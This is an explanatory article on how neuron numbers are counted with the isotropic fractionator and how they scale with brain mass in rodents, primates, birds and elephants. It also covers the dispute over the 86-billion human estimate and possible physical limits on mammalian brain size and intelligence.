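# Neuron counts in primates and birds, and whether mammalian brains have reached a limit on intelligence

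## Background: brain size, neuron number and the idea of a limit

Comparative neuroscience studies how brains differ between species and how those differences relate to behaviour. For most of its history, the field relied mainly on brain size, because weighing a brain is much easier than counting its nerve cells. Since 2005, neuroscientists have counted the nerve cells of many species using a faster method, the isotropic fractionator, which dissolves brain tissue before counting. The counts do not follow brain size in the way most neuroscientists had expected, and they bear on the older question of whether mammalian brains, including the human brain, are near the limit of what their design allows.

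Ravens show why brain size is a doubtful guide to intelligence. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) lists the raven's brain at 14.5 cubic centimetres and the chimpanzee's at 368.4. Fresh brain tissue weighs about 1.036 grams per cubic centimetre, according to *Indices of comparative cognition*, so a raven's brain weighs roughly 15 grams and a chimpanzee's roughly 380. Yet the two species had the same perfect score on a test of impulse control, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that young ravens performed much like adult apes on a broader set of tasks. One possible explanation is that a raven's brain has far more neurons than its weight would suggest.

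### What a brain is made of

Neurons are the cells that carry and process signals. Each has a cell body that contains the nucleus. Branches called dendrites receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon sends them on. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. The brain's other cells are mostly glia, which support and insulate neurons, but also include the cells that line the blood vessels. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Suzana Herculano-Houzel, whose laboratory developed the isotropic fractionator, estimates that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and about as many other cells.

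The brain's grey matter is made up of cell bodies, dendrites and local connections. White matter consists mainly of long axons, many of them wrapped in myelin, a fatty sheath that speeds up signals. Signals still take time to travel between neurons, and this conduction delay grows with distance.

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and anatomists usually include the white matter beneath it when they weigh it. It handles much of perception, planning and, in humans, language. The cerebellum, a smaller and more finely folded structure at the back of the brain, adjusts movement and also works in loops with the cortex on other tasks. The weights of the two structures are a poor guide to how many neurons each contains. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, report that the human cortex weighs 1,233 grams and has 16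 billion neurons, while the cerebellum has 69 billion and the rest of the brain, from the brainstem up to the basal ganglia, has about 0.7 billion. The cerebellum therefore contains four in five human neurons but makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass.

Birds have a cerebellum but no layered cortex like that of mammals. Both groups have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals most of it is cortex, typically in six layers. The bird pallium has comparable functions but lacks those layers, though Pika and colleagues cite recent anatomical research that found a cell arrangement in it reminiscent of the cortex. The two lineages separated some 300 million years ago, so their brains have had a long time to evolve differently.

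### Why weight stood in for number

Until recently, researchers could measure a brain's weight reliably but not its number of cells. Herculano-Houzel (2011) points out in *Not All Brains Are Made the Same* that published densities for the human cortex ranged from 8,750 to 48,100 neurons per cubic millimetre, and that multiplying a density by the volume of the cortex carries the error into the total. For extinct animals, researchers have to rely on brain size, because a fossil skull can preserve the size of a brain but none of its cells, as *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* notes.

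Researchers therefore had to rely on brain size, and they had a respectable theoretical reason to do so. Jerison (1989), in *Brain Size*, called the weight or volume of a brain a "natural biological statistic" from which one could estimate a species' total capacity to process information. He took the number of cortical neurons to be one of the quantities that vary with brain size.

Humans do not have the largest brains, either in absolute terms or relative to body mass. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms. The elephant's is two to three times heavier, and those of several whales and dolphins are four to six times heavier. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* gives figures of 0.6 grams for the brain of a 20-gram mouse, which is 3%.

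Jerison's solution was the encephalization quotient, or EQ: the mass of an animal's brain divided by the mass one would expect in a mammal of its size. With both masses in grams, the usual formula is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

The exponent of 2/3 matches how a body's surface area scales with its volume. The expected brain mass is 12 grams for a one-kilogram mammal and 48 grams for an eight-kilogram one, since eight times the body mass predicts only four times the brain mass. For a 70-kilogram human, it is about 204 grams. The actual human brain is more than seven times that, which gives humans the highest quotient by a wide margin. The quotient is based on the idea that a body of a given size needs a certain amount of brain to run it, and that any brain beyond that is available for more intelligent behavior.

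The encephalization quotient (EQ) is a poor guide to cognitive ability in other animals. Capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) note in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant has an EQ of 1.3, level with the camel, the walrus and the squirrel. Part of the problem is that EQ is a ratio of actual to expected brain mass. If two animals have an EQ of 2 and expected brain masses of 10 and 200 grams, the first has 10 grams more brain than expected and the second has 200 grams more. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* similarly argues that a high EQ should count for more in a larger brain.

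A deeper problem with both raw size and EQ is that they treat a gram of brain as the same thing in every species. The German neurologist Franz Nissl had observed in 1898 that neurons lie further apart in larger brains, and later measurements agreed. But most comparative work assumed that neuron density fell with brain size along the same curve in all mammals, so that two brains of equal weight would have about equal numbers of neurons, whatever the species.

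Behaviour already gave some reason to doubt that brains of the same size have the same number of neurons. A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, and a capybara's brain is about as heavy as a rhesus monkey's. If each pair has the same number of neurons, neuron number cannot explain why the animals behave so differently. Counting synapses instead would not help, because the limited evidence suggests that synapses are about equally dense across species, so their total would also track brain size. Alternatively, the brains in each pair may be built differently, and Herculano-Houzel's counts support this. The cortex of an agouti, a large South American rodent, weighs 17.7 grams and has 795 million neurons, while an owl monkey's weighs 15.7 grams and has 1.5 billion.

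### The power law

Neuroscientists describe the relation between mass and neuron number within a group of animals, the group's scaling rule, with a power law:

M = aN^b

Here M is the mass of the brain (or of one part of it), N is its number of neurons, and a and b are constants fitted to the group's data. The exponent b determines how fast mass grows as neurons are added, and a scales the mass at any given number of neurons.

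Neuron density is the number of neurons divided by the mass, N/M. Substituting the power law for M gives

density = N / (aN^b) = (1/a) × N^(1−b).

So density always varies with N raised to the power 1 − b. If b equals 1, this exponent is zero and density stays the same however large the brain becomes. If b is greater than 1, density falls as neurons are added, and if b were less than 1, density would rise.

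As a hypothetical example, suppose two groups of animals each include a species with a billion neurons in a 10-gram brain, but b is 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other.

| Neurons | Mass, b = 1 | Neurons per gram, b = 1 | Mass, b = 1.5 | Neurons per gram, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 g | 100 million | 10 g | 100 million |
| 10 billion | 100 g | 100 million | 316 g | 32 million |
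| 100 billion | 1,000 g | 100 million | 10,000 g | 10 million |

The two groups' smallest brains are identical, but at 100 billion neurons the first group's brain weighs one kilogram, which a human-sized animal could carry, and the second's weighs ten. These exponents are plausible, since Herculano-Houzel's figures for whole brains are about 1.0 in primates and 1.5 in rodents. Real data also fit the algebra. Across the cortices of the non-primate mammals that Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas analysed, mass scales with neuron number to the power 1.688, and neuron density to the power −0.688.

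The constant a deserves as much attention as b but gets less. Two groups can both have an exponent of 1 and still differ in neuron density. If one has 10 grams of brain tissue per billion neurons and the other has 5, the second is twice as dense at every size.

Neuron density also gives a rough measure of neuron size, which here includes the dendrites and the whole axon. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches. Dividing the number of stones by the volume of the bowl shows whether the peaches are large or small, but not whether the flesh or the stone has grown. The comparison works because the density of other brain cells varies little between species, so a drop in neuron density must come mostly from larger neurons.

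These rules describe differences between species and do not carry over to individuals. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, found that among adult male mice of similar age, those with more neurons had smaller cells rather than heavier brains. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, also distinguished the pattern across species from the pattern within a species, where a larger brain does not necessarily have more neurons.

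### Three kinds of ceiling

The power law has no upper limit. For a trillion neurons, the b = 1 column gives a ten-kilogram brain, but it doesn't account for the possibility that such a brain might need more energy than the animal could supply or work too slowly to be useful. A ceiling, meaning a limit beyond which a given brain design cannot be improved, has to come from physics or biology. It could apply to neuron density, neuron number or intelligence, and people who refer to "the limit" of the mammalian brain do not always say which they mean. Headroom, the distance between what existing brains achieve and the ceiling, is ambiguous in the same way.

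Neuron density has a limit because each neuron takes up space. It needs a nucleus, dendrites and an axon, and the tissue around it needs glia and blood vessels. How close a brain comes to that limit depends a good deal on the type of neuron. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in one African elephant's brain and found about 2,000 per milligram in the cortex and 214,000 in the cerebellum, where most of the neurons are tiny granule cells. Because density can differ about a hundredfold within one brain, a single figure for mammalian brain tissue can be misleading.

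Food could also limit the number of neurons. According to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons, so energy needs limit brain expansion more tightly than earlier estimates had suggested. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, thinks heat and metabolism alone are unlikely to constrain the human brain until it reaches at least ten times its present size. Both could be right, since Hofman is asking mainly whether blood could supply and cool a bigger brain, and an animal with such a brain might still be unable to find enough to eat.

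Hofman does see a limit on intelligence, which he attributes to wiring. If every unit in a network connects to every other, U units need U(U − 1) connections: 90 for ten units, but 9,900 for a hundred. No large brain can sustain that many connections, so as brains grow, each neuron must connect directly to a smaller share of the others. Even so, white matter expands faster than grey. Hofman's curves for monkeys, apes and humans imply that white matter would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain, compared with about a third of the human brain. Near 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the human volume, the space left for the cerebellum and other structures below the cortex starts to shrink. He argues that a brain beyond that size would have more cortical neurons but integrate their activity less well. This is an extrapolation to more than twice the size of any brain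 on the curve, and it assumes that the brain's design stays the same.

Conduction delay can also limit circuits at a much smaller scale. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates the maximum size of a local circuit in which every neuron lies close enough to every other to form a synapse. If the circuit can tolerate delays of about a millisecond, that maximum is close to the size of a cortical column, a small vertical block of cortex. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* considers a limit on intelligence that does not come from the brain's size or structure.

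An animal can be far from one of these limits and close to another. For example, a hypothetical animal might have a 1,000-gram brain with 50 billion neurons, or 50 million per gram, in tissue that could physically hold 100 million per gram. Its neuron density could double. But if it could find food for only 60 billion neurons, its neuron count could rise by only 20%, and packing those neurons as tightly as possible would give it a 600-gram brain. The extra 10 billion neurons would not necessarily make it more intelligent. They might add very little if its intelligence is limited by slow communication between distant brain regions.

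Denser packing might also let an animal think better without any new neurons. If the same 50 billion neurons were packed twice as densely, the brain would halve in volume, and distances inside it would shrink by about a fifth, because length scales with the cube root of volume. Delays would also fall by about a fifth if signals travelled as fast as before. That is a big assumption, because thinning the axons is one of the obvious ways to save space, and thinner axons conduct more slowly.

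Elephants show that having more neurons does not always make a species more intelligent. An elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times the human total of 86 billion, so the human number is clearly not the most that a mammal can have. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. Its cortex has more than twice the mass of the human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in humans. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognitive ability, provided the cerebellum has enough neurons to work with the cortex. She inferred this from one elephant and a general impression of how clever elephants are. Still, any proposed limit on neuron number has to specify which part of the brain it applies to.

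## How neurons are counted, and how accurate the counts are

The neuron totals for the elephant and the human brain both come from the isotropic fractionator, a method Herculano-Houzel developed with Roberto Lent. Neurons are spread very unevenly through brain tissue, so a small sample of intact tissue can be badly unrepresentative. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports that some pieces of one chimpanzee's primary visual cortex had 53,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and others had 234,000. The isotropic fractionator avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a liquid and mixing it well, so that any drop is representative. The name refers to this liquid, since "isotropic" means the same in all directions.

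Biologists were grinding up brains and counting the nuclei long before 2005. Critics worried that grinding destroyed some of the cells, and from the 1960s counting in thin sections became the standard. In 2005, Herculano-Houzel and Lent revived the older approach and added an antibody that marks neurons, so researchers can count both total cells and neurons from one batch of liquid.

### From a brain to a number

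*The Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel, 2014) gives the laboratory protocol. The researcher flushes the animal's blood vessels with saline and then with the fixative paraformaldehyde. The researcher then removes the brain and leaves it in more fixative for two to four weeks. By then the cell nuclei are tough enough to survive grinding. The researcher strips off the outer membrane and the larger blood vessels, cuts out the regions of interest and weighs them.

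Each piece then goes into a glass grinder with a detergent solution. The detergent dissolves the membrane around each cell but not the one around its nucleus, so after 10 to 30 minutes of grinding by hand only loose nuclei remain. Researchers have to divide a large structure into portions of about a gram and rinse the grinder repeatedly, since nuclei left on the glass won't be counted.

Next the researcher adds DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA and glows blue under ultraviolet light, then tops up the liquid to an exact volume and mixes it. The researcher puts four samples into counting chambers, which are glass slides with a fine grid, and counts every blue nucleus in the central grid, which covers 0.0001 millilitres of liquid. If there are fewer than about 50 nuclei, the liquid is too dilute for a reliable count, and the researcher concentrates it in a centrifuge. If the standard deviation of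 the four counts is at least 15% of their average, the researcher mixes the liquid again or counts more samples.

Up to this point the count includes every kind of cell. To pick out the neurons, the researcher treats a small amount of the liquid with an antibody to NeuN, a protein present in the nuclei of most types of neuron but not in other cells. A fluorescent label makes the antibody visible. The researcher examines at least 500 nuclei and notes what share of them carry the label. The arithmetic is then

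total cells = average count × 10,000 × volume of liquid in millilitres

neurons = total cells × share of nuclei with NeuN

Suppose a one-gram piece of cortex ends up in 40 millilitres of liquid, and the four counts are 152, 163, 149 and 160. The average is 156 and the standard deviation is about 4% of that, well inside the limit. There are 156 × 10,000 = 1.56 million nuclei per millilitre, or 62.4 million in the full 40 millilitres. If 110 of 500 nuclei carry the NeuN label, 22% of the cells are neurons, so the piece contains 13.7 million neurons and 48.7 million other cells. These invented figures are close to the real averages for a gram of human cortex with its white matter.

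Chance error in this example comes mostly from the labelling step. The four samples contain 624 nuclei in total, and a random count of that size is typically off by about its square root, here 25 nuclei or 4%. The share of neurons depends on only 110 labelled nuclei, so its typical error is about 8%. Herculano-Houzel therefore advises counting more nuclei where neurons are scarce. In the cerebellum, where about 80% of cells are neurons, counting 500 nuclei gives an error of only about 2%. Chance errors also tend to cancel out over the many portions of a large brain, but errors that always go in the same direction do not.

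### What grinding destroys

The liquid doesn't show where any cell was, such as which layer of the cortex a neuron came from. Synapses, dendrites and axons are gone too, so the researcher can't tell what a neuron connected to or how long its axon was. Many standard markers for cell types don't work either, because they bind to material outside the nucleus, which the detergent has washed away. A tiny granule cell from the cerebellum and a large cortical neuron with an axon many centimetres long each count as one neuron.

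*Total Number Is Important*, a defence of the older section-based methods, objects that the fractionator destroys the arrangement of cells, which is essential to understanding how a region works. It also points out that researchers must be able to cut a region out accurately before grinding it, which rules out single layers and very small regions. These limits are a minor handicap for comparing whole cortices across species, but a serious one for finding out whether densely packed neurons are also well connected, since the fractionator provides no evidence about connections.

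### Where the counts go wrong

The method assumes that each cell has exactly one nucleus and, as Teles and colleagues note in their fish study, that all the cells have reached the liquid. Most violations of these assumptions lower the count. Specks of unground tissue hide nuclei, and poor fixation lets the grinder break them. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* lists damaged nuclei as a reason the fractionator may undercount, and adds that sorting the cells into types depends entirely on how specific the stains are.

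NeuN misses some neurons, the best known being the Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum. *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports about 15 million of them. The whole cerebellum has some 69 billion neurons, so leaving out the Purkinje cells lowers the total by about 0.02%.

Counts for the brainstem and its neighbouring structures are more prone to this error. In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) counted 0.69 billion neurons and 7.73 billion other cells there. They acknowledge that the neuron count must be too low because several groups of neurons in the region lack NeuN. If a tenth of the cells counted as non-neuronal were really neurons, the neuron count for this region would more than double, but the total for the whole brain would rise by less than 1%.

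Labelling can also fail for reasons unrelated to the type of neuron. In tissue that has spent more than two months in fixative, the antibody may no longer recognise NeuN unless the researcher first heats the nuclei. Unlabelled neurons would be counted as "other cells", so the total cell count would stay the same and would not show the error. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* describes using one NeuN antibody for birds and another for reptiles. Any comparison between the two groups therefore assumes that both antibodies mark about the same share of neurons.

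Measurements also depend on where the brain is cut. Azevedo and colleagues left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the pathologists who removed the brains had not all cut at the same level. Leaving it out barely changes the neuron total, but dissection can change density substantially. The human cortex accounts for 82% of brain mass with its white matter and 42% without. Nearly all of its neurons are in the grey matter, so the same 16.3 billion neurons come to about 13 million per gram with the white matter and 26 million without it. Densities from two species can't be meaningfully compared if one laboratory trimmed off the white matter and the other did not.

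### Counting in sections

The main alternative is stereology, which estimates the number of cells in a region by counting those in a small, systematic sample of it. The researcher cuts the region into thin sections and stains, for example, every tenth one, then places a regular grid over each stained section and counts the cells inside a small box at each grid point. Dividing the count by the fraction of tissue sampled gives an estimate of the total. If the boxes cover a thousandth of the area and half the thickness of every tenth section, each cell counted represents 10 × 1,000 × 2 = 20,000 cells.

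Double counting is a classic problem, because the knife cuts through some nuclei and leaves a piece in each of two neighbouring sections. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis in Central Nervous System Diseases* describes an early remedy, Abercrombie's correction, which multiplies the raw count by M/(M + L), where M is the thickness of the section and L is the average height of a nucleus. With 20-micrometre sections and 10-micrometre nuclei, the corrected count is two thirds of the raw count. Modern stereologists avoid the correction by counting a cell only if the top of its nucleus comes into focus inside the box, which prevents double counting because each nucleus has only one top.

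Stereology preserves the anatomy, and a researcher can use it on a single layer of cortex. But it is slow and takes training, and the sampling is hard to get right in a large, varied structure. Cells near the cut surfaces can also fall out of the section. Miller and colleagues found that the top and bottom tenths of their sections each contained only about 40% of the average number of cells, and counting through the full thickness would have made their total about 13% too low. They left out the surfaces, as stereologists usually do, but the density of cells still fell by about 20% from one side of the middle region to the other, apparently because the knife had compressed the tissue.

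Stereology is therefore not a perfect standard for judging the fractionator. Agreement between the two is still good evidence that a count is accurate, because the methods have different sources of error. The fractionator can lose nuclei that burst during grinding, while stereology can miscount nuclei at the cut surfaces of a section.

### How well the two methods agree

In the chimpanzee study, Miller and colleagues compared the counting methods directly, using the brain of a 53-year-old female. They flattened the cortex of the right hemisphere, cut its primary visual area into 61 pieces and ground up each one. They then counted the nuclei both by eye and with a flow cytometer, a machine that counts particles as they pass through a laser beam. They sliced the same area of the left hemisphere and used stereology.

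| | Fractionator, by eye | Fractionator, by machine | Stereology |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 998 million | 1,016 million | 961 million |
| Neurons | 652 million | 665 million | 695 million |
| Cells per mm³ | 192,000 | 196,000 | 197,000 |
| Neurons per mm³ | 126,000 | 128,000 | 146,000 |

The average of the two fractionator counts was about 5% higher than the stereology count for all cells and 5% lower for neurons. The gap for neuron density was 13%, the only statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that some white matter got into the flattened samples, that flattening stretched the tissue and inflated its volume, or that grinding destroyed some neurons.

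The study can't separate these explanations, because each method was used on a different hemisphere. In humans the visual area differs in size between hemispheres by 5 to 13%, so some of the disagreement may reflect a real difference in anatomy. That difference could also hide a counting error. Miller and colleagues note that the right side is usually larger, so a count 5% lower on that side may mean the fractionator lost more than 5% of the neurons.

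An earlier study by Lewitus and colleagues, which also counted neurons in sections of chimpanzee visual cortex, reported about 209,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, 43% more than the stereological figure in the table. Miller and colleagues attribute this to differences in fixation, staining and sampling, including the omission of the outermost layer of cortex. The gap between the two laboratories, both counting in sections, is more than three times the gap between two methods used in one laboratory.

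Bahney and von Bartheld validated the fractionator again in 2014 by comparing it with stereology and DNA extraction for counting glia. According to Herculano-Houzel, they and Miller's group independently found that the fractionator gave results similar to stereology in far less time. "Independently" needs a small qualification, because Jon Kaas, who co-wrote the chimpanzee study, also publishes with her. A test on glia can help show whether grinding destroys nuclei, but not whether NeuN labels all the neurons.

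Older evidence also supports the method. The fractionator gave about equal numbers of neurons and other cells in the human brain, and *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells in the human brain* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, reports that counts in tissue sections had supported a ratio of about one to one all along. Textbooks had long claimed ten glia for every neuron, so without those earlier counts one could suspect that the grinder was destroying huge numbers of glia.

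### The dispute over 86 billion

The best-known result from the fractionator is also one of its less secure ones. Azevedo and colleagues counted the cells in the brains of four men from São Paulo, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of non-neurological causes and had no cognitive impairment. Counting each brain took four to six weeks. The average was 86.1 billion neurons (standard deviation 8.1 billion, range 78.8 to 95.4 billion). This replaced the earlier figure of 100 billion, which nobody seems to have measured.

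The mathematician Alain Goriely challenged the new number in the journal *Brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, first worked out the individual counts, which the original paper does not give. With four brains and a published minimum and maximum, only two values are unknown, and the average and standard deviation determine both. The four counts were 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated the 95% confidence interval for the average in the population from which the men came:

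86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4 = 86.1 ± 13 billion

The multiplier of 3.182 is large because four brains give a poor estimate of how much brains vary. So the data are compatible with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. The entry in BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological quantities, omits this uncertainty. It gives the "range" as plus or minus 8.12 billion, which is the standard deviation of the four brains.

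Goriely's other argument, which is more damaging, uses counts that Lent's group made with the same technique in five women aged 71 to 84, also without cognitive impairment. The counts were 62.1, 63.3, 67.3, 72.0 and 72.1 billion neurons. Their average, 67.3 billion, is 22% below the men's, and the highest is below the lowest of the men's counts. The gap of 19 billion between the averages is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

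The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams compared with 1,509 for the men's. Scaling the women's average neuron count up in proportion to brain mass would raise it to 78.6 billion and close more than half of the gap. But among the women, heavier brains did not have more neurons, and the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion. Age could also contribute to the gap, though Goriely cites evidence that the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. Herculano-Houzel and three co-authors suggested in 2015 that biological variation might account for differences of 25% or more. Goriely replies that variation on that scale should also have appeared within each group, and it did not. The remaining possibility is that the two studies handled the tissue in systematically different ways, but nobody has identified such a difference.

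Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original estimate. He stresses that post-mortem work on human brains is difficult and depends heavily on good cellular markers, and he recommends caution in using such estimates. The difficulty is a fair explanation for using only four brains, but it does not narrow the interval.

Goriely's argument is stronger. The nine brains average about 76 billion neurons, and "somewhere between 60 and 100 billion" is more defensible than 86 billion. The fractionator's figure for the cortex, 16.3 billion, is also less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Azevedo and colleagues list earlier estimates of 3, 7, 14, 19 to 23 and 21 to 26 billion, and the highest of these is 59% above their own. The earlier estimates for the cerebellum were 101 billion and 70 billion, the second of which is almost exactly what they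 found.

### How large an error would matter

Counting errors distort comparisons between species only if they differ from one species to another. If grinding destroyed a fifth of the neurons in every brain, the totals would be too low but the ratios between species would still be correct. The ratio is furthest off when the errors are in opposite directions. If one count is 10% too high and the other 10% too low, the ratio between them is off by a factor of 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. With errors of 20% the factor is 1.5, and with errors of 50% it is 3. Two counts have to differ by more than this factor to safely conclude that one brain has more neurons than the other.

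| Comparison | Ratio | Safe at 10%? | Safe at 20%? | Safe at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old human figure (100 billion) and new (86 billion) | 1.2 | No | No | No |
| Average of the four men and of the five women | 1.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Neuron density of owl monkey and agouti cortex | 2.1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neurons in human and elephant cortex | 2.9 | Yes | Yes | No, narrowly |
| Neurons in human cerebellum and cortex | 4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

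Errors of 10% are ordinary, and the error in the chimpanzee validation was about that size. Errors of 20% or a little more are plausible when researchers have only one animal, as with the African elephant and with the minke whale in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (whale counts are also disputed). Among the nine human brains, the lowest count was 18% below the average and the highest was 26% above it, so an estimate based on a single human brain could easily have been off by that much. Counts for two brains that went through the same procedure would be off by 50% in opposite directions only if something went badly wrong. Errors that large are more of a concern when the counts come from different laboratories or methods.

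Counting errors affect scaling exponents less than they affect any single comparison. An error of the same percentage in every species changes the constant a in M = aN^b but not the exponent b. To distort b, the error would have to grow or shrink with brain size. Suppose that density is constant in some group, so that b is 1, and that its largest brain has a thousand times as many neurons as its smallest. If researchers counted the smallest correctly but missed half of the neurons in the largest, they would find a 500-fold increase in neurons for a thousandfold increase in mass. The exponent between those two brains would be log 1,000/log 500, or 1.11, which is noticeably wrong but still far below the 1.5 of rodents. Azevedo and colleagues estimated that a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms if it followed the rodent rule and 1.45 kilograms if it followed the primate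 one. No error discussed here could account for that thirtyfold gap.

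## Neuron numbers in primates and other mammals

The thirtyfold gap between the rodent rule and the primate rule comes from two small sets of counts. Herculano-Houzel, Bruno Mota and Roberto Lent published the rodent counts in 2006, and Herculano-Houzel and three co-authors published the primate counts in 2007. Researchers have since counted dozens more species. The contrast has held up, but the primate rule is less exact than the usual description of it as "linear" suggests.

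### Six rodents and six primates

The rodents ranged from the mouse to the capybara, which can weigh over 40 kilograms. BioNumbers' *Comparative cellular composition of the brains of six rodent species* reports that body mass varies more than a thousandfold across the six, brain mass less than two hundredfold, and the number of neurons only 22-fold. If neuron density were constant, 22 times the neurons would need 22 times the brain mass. The exponent that fits the rodents, 1.55, implies about 120 times the brain mass.

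BioNumbers' *Cellular composition of primate brains* lists six primate species, from the marmoset to the macaque, plus the tree shrew, a small mammal closely related to primates. Gabi and colleagues later counted the neurons of five more primates. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that these five followed the same rules as the first six. The table gives her exponents, calculated without humans, and the increase in mass each implies for ten times as many neurons.

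| | Rodent exponent | Increase in mass | Primate exponent | Increase in mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 35 times | 1.056 | 11 times |
| Cortex | 1.744 | 55 times | 1.077 | 12 times |
| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 24 times | 0.990 | 10 times |
| Rest of brain | 1.153 | 14 times | 1.013 | 10 times |

The difference is largest in the cortex, where a tenfold increase in neurons adds more than four times as much mass in a rodent as in a primate.

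Real animals show the same thing. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey's weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion. In the cortex alone, the capuchin has 1.1 billion and the capybara 0.3 billion. The owl monkey and the agouti differ in a similar way. The owl monkey's whole brain has roughly 1.5 billion neurons, about twice the agouti's 0.8 billion, and its cortex has 442 million, about four times the agouti's 113 million.

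### Larger neurons in larger brains

Since lower density means larger neurons, the exponents also show how neuron size changes as brains gain neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons has 35 times the mass, so it has on average 3.5 times as much tissue per neuron. For the same increase in neurons, tissue per neuron grows 5.5 times in the rodent cortex but only about 1.1 times in a primate brain, so a large monkey's neurons are, on average, barely bigger than a small monkey's.

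In their 2014 comparison of 41 mammals, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite a mathematical model that formalizes this inference. It estimates the average mass of a neuron as 0.649 × density^(−1.004), so halving the density almost exactly doubles the estimated mass. Elston and Manger measured dendrites directly and found that they grow steeply with cortex size in rodents but much less in primates. Their measurements are good independent support for the inference because they don't depend on cell counts.

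In the same comparison, one rule fitted the cortex of every group except primates. The comparison included 10 rodents and rabbits, 15 primates, hoofed mammals, shrews and moles, a tree shrew, and a varied group of African mammals related to elephants. Since such distantly related groups share the rule, the researchers infer that early mammals followed it too and that primates departed from it. *Corrigendum* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2015) slightly adjusted some of the comparison's exponents because of errors in the data on hoofed mammals.

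Under the common rule, hoofed mammals need a much heavier cortex than primates to hold the same number of neurons. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, counted the neurons of a pig, a springbok, a blesbok, a kudu and a young giraffe. The kudu, a large antelope, and the pig-tailed macaque both have about 800 million cortical neurons, but the kudu's cortex weighs 212 grams and the macaque's weighs 36. The giraffe and the rhesus monkey both have 1.7 billion, but the giraffe's cortex weighs 390 grams and the monkey's weighs 70. The figures are rough because the study used one animal per species, but error could not plausibly explain a fivefold difference in mass.

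Small primates don't stand out in this way. Their cortical neuron density overlaps with that of other mammals with equally small brains, and the groups separate only as brains get larger. Primates therefore seem to have started with ordinary small neurons and kept them small while adding more. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues argue that the primary visual cortex, which is unusually dense and holds about a third of all cortical neurons in monkeys, can't explain the primate lead by itself. It would give monkeys an advantage of about 30%, but they have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents or hoofed mammals with a cortex of similar mass.

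### The human brain on the primate line

The first scaling rules for primates came from brains no heavier than a macaque's, which weighs about 90 grams. Researchers can extend these rules to predict the neuron count of a primate with a human-sized brain of 1.5 kilograms, about 16 times heavier. Herculano-Houzel compares this prediction with the human counts and with the prediction for a rodent with a brain of the same size.

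| | Rodent rule, 1.5 kg | Primate rule, 1.5 kg | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons, cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Neurons, cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |
| Mass of cortex | 1,154 g | 1,412 g | 1,233 g |
| Mass of cerebellum | 133 g | 121 g | 154 g |

(The primate predictions don't add up exactly, because each comes from a separate fit.)

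For the whole human brain, the primate rule is off by only 7 billion neurons, while the rodent rule is off by a factor of seven. This is the main evidence for calling the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. It is fairly strong, since a curve fitted to small monkeys could easily have been wrong for a brain so much larger than theirs.

The human cortex and cerebellum fit the rule less well than the brain as a whole. The cortex has about a third fewer neurons than predicted, and a surplus in the cerebellum makes up most of the shortfall. This is partly because the human cortex is lighter than predicted, but even for its actual mass the rule predicts about 22 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel describes the cortex as slightly below expectations, which seems to understate the gap. The size of the gap depends on which human count is used. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists averages ranging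 from 10.2 billion cortical neurons, less than half the number expected for a cortex of that mass, to 21 billion, which almost matches it.

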